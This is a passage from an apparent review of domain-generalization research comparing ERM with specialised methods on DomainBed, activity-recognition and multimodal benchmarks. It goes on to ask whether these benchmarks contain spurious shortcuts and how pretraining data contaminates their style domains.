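ERM comes first on PACS, and MLDG is 0.3 points ahead of it over the four datasets. Most of these gaps are too small to rank the methods. On PACS, DomainBed's first version gave 85.7 ± 0.5 for ERM and 84.4 ± 1.1 for IRM, where ± marks the standard error over three repetitions. The 1.3-point difference is about the size of its standard error. IRM and DANN also each scored 0.9 points higher in that version than in the table. So the results give no sign that the specialised methods are better than ERM, but do not show that these methods are worse.

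ERM's results also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Cho and colleagues list ERM results on PACS of 79.9% with plain SGD, 84.2% with the widely used Adam, and 88.2% with FAD, which searches for flat minima. These results span 8.3 points, compared with 2.9 points for the methods in the table.

The table has no row for subnetwork selection. Researchers have mostly tested masks on data with a planted or known shortcut, such as coloured digits and CelebA, and the networks and baselines vary from paper to paper. Domain-Aware Pruning is an exception, since its tests include PACS, but one method with its own ERM baseline gives little basis for comparing pruning with the other two families.

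### Larger comparisons in 2026

DomainBed covers only images, and its first results date from 2020. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They tested separately on datasets held out of training and on new phone positions on the body. They compared ERM with 12 other training objectives, including Group DRO, Fish and Fishr, on four kinds of network. They did not test MLDG or DANN, though one objective included adversarial alignment.

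No objective significantly beat ERM in aggregate on new datasets, and several were significantly worse. None differed significantly from ERM on new positions. ERM++ came closest on new datasets, with a gain of 0.8 points that was not statistically significant. It is ordinary training with a warm-up for the classifier, more controlled fine-tuning and averaged weights.

Combining methods worked better, and the most useful addition was DDG, a change to the network that adjusts its convolutional filters to each input. On new datasets, DDG alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points, and DDG with ERM++ raised it by 2.9 points, to 70.5%. On new positions, DDG, ERM++ and self-supervised pretraining together raised accuracy by 4.9 points, to 52.5%. These combinations were the best of 260 ranked by test accuracy, so their gains are probably somewhat inflated. But the ten best combinations on new datasets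 all included DDG, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Model selection was again a problem. Napoli and Borin saved each network every 100 steps and used the training domains to choose which version to keep. For the best combinations of all three kinds of change, the chosen versions beat ERM by 2.3 points on new datasets and 2.0 on new positions, while the versions that did best on the test data beat it by 4.3 and 7.6. Picking the best of 100 versions on the test data overstates the achievable gain, but the gap of more than 5 points on new positions suggests that training often produces a better model than the one selected.

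Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and chose between them by training-domain validation. The table gives average accuracy on held-out domains, and its last column is for networks trained on the target domain itself. JAT is an adversarial method that uses gradient reversal, as DANN does.

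| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer "only marginal improvements" over ERM, but their results are better than that suggests. Two methods, JAT and MOOSA, beat ERM in all ten comparisons (four combinations of inputs on each action dataset, plus motor faults and sentiment). JAT's margin was 0.5 to 4.1 points and MOOSA's was 1.0 to 8.3. MOOSA also trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, so its advantage may come from a richer training signal rather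 than from anything specific to domains.

There is better support for the warning about rankings, because a method's success on one task did not reliably predict its success on another. MBCD, the best method in the table on kitchen actions, came last on motor faults, below ERM.

Results on language models look more like DomainBed's. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that use a language model's internal features to detect malicious prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the usual test and a test on datasets held out of training was 8.4 points. Seven standard remedies, including DANN, changed performance on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The suggested reason is that the features that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify a malicious prompt, so removing the first set damages the second.

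### Recent methods that report gains

Papers on new methods still report improvements on DomainBed's datasets, usually of a few points. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, reran ERM and 12 other existing methods under one protocol. ERM averaged 68.7% over the four datasets in the PACS table, and only two of the other 12 did better: CDANN with 68.9% and RDM with 69.4%. CDANN had come last on PACS in the older results.

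CPCNet, the method proposed in the same paper, looks for directions along which the features vary in all the domains. It scored 85.5 ± 0.3 on PACS, compared with 84.1 ± 0.3 for ERM, but its average over the four datasets was only 0.8 points higher than ERM's. Replacing ResNet-50 with a much newer network raised CPCNet's average from 69.5% to 76.6%. The comparison includes ERM only on ResNet-50, so it does not show whether CPCNet outperforms ERM on the newer network.

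*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a network made of several specialised parts. The network scored 86.0 ± 0.3 on PACS, compared with 83.8 ± 0.8 for ERM and 81.1 ± 0.5 for IRM, but an existing mixture-of-experts network scored 87.3 ± 0.1. The new network is 2.2 points ahead of the ERM result in its own paper, but only half a point ahead of the 85.5% that other papers reprint.

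The meta-learning method of Yeom and colleagues averaged 73.0% on the four datasets, 4.1 points above the reprinted figure for ERM and 3.8 above MLDG's. In an ablation on VLCS, ERM scored 77.5% and MLDG 77.2%. Adding the loss that pulls together features of the same class from different domains raised ERM's accuracy to 79.6%. Meta-learning then raised it to 80.2%, and blending examples inside the network raised it to 81.0%, so meta-learning supplied 0.6 points of the 3.5-point gain over ERM.

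### Do the benchmarks contain the failure?

The methods may gain so little because the tests do not contain the problem these methods were designed to solve. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy outside it, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. In Vedantam and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, for example, error on held-back data from the training domains predicted fairly well how the networks would rank on a new domain.

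Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks with this pattern do not test for spurious features. In Colored MNIST, for example, a network that relies more on colour does better in training and worse at test, so the two accuracies move in opposite directions. If they rise together instead, whatever helps in training must mostly help in the new domain too, so ERM is a sensible method.

A benchmark can still contain shortcuts when accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in a new domain rise together. Suppose a weak network scores 70% in the training domains and 55% in a new one, and a strong network scores 95% and 75%. A third network that ignored a shortcut such as the background might score 93% and 85%. When the networks in a study differ a lot in general quality, that difference can hide the effect of a shortcut.

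The datasets' contents are consistent with Salaudeen and colleagues' argument. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that DomainBed's datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, have no explicit spurious correlation between domain and label. Waterbirds and CelebA contain shortcuts, but their test sets have no unseen domain. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) draws the same distinction. In PACS-like benchmarks, the style of a picture does not reveal its class, so a network that has trouble with sketches may lack features that work on line drawings rather than have learned a false rule.

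Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about the datasets. They point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a few labelled cartoons. They ask why a network trained only on realistic photographs should be able to recognise cartoons, and how anyone could establish the best accuracy possible without training on cartoons.

### Pretraining and test-like images

Large-scale pretraining has made the older benchmarks even harder to interpret. CLIP, which was trained on web-scale data, does well on them without training on their labels. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how different the domains within each benchmark look to a network and found them poorly separated. It concludes that these tests are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data already contained similar images.

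Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this explanation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). An earlier study had removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. But a network tested on a sketch of a dog can benefit from having seen millions of other sketches, even if it never saw that one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the presence of such images in the training data *domain contamination*, to distinguish it from contamination with copies of the test images.

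Researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION, a public collection of web images used to train versions of CLIP, as natural, ambiguous or "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions. With near-copies removed, the share was still at least 6.4%. When the researchers trained CLIP only on 57 million natural images, it did markedly worse on renditions, so a good part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having seen such pictures in training.

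ImageNet contains far fewer renditions, an estimated 0.4% to 1.2%, but that could still be 15,000 pictures. Several test sets also contained images from the wrong category. In four of DomainNet's six styles, these made up at least 5% of the images, for example photographs among the paintings. A high score on a "new" style can therefore reflect the coverage of the pretraining data instead of an ability to generalise beyond it. Pretraining on sketches is still a good solution for someone who needs a classifier that works on sketches.

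ERM's strong results could mean that it already learns most of what can transfer to a new domain, or that the benchmarks rarely contain the shortcuts that the other methods target. If the second explanation were sufficient, those methods should clearly outperform ERM when a shortcut is added to the data.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared specialised methods with ERM on clinical data containing artificial shortcuts. Some methods beat ERM, but the gains were significant only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied entirely on the shortcut and did worse than chance once the correlation was reversed. The specialised methods still performed far worse than ERM trained on the same data without the shortcut.
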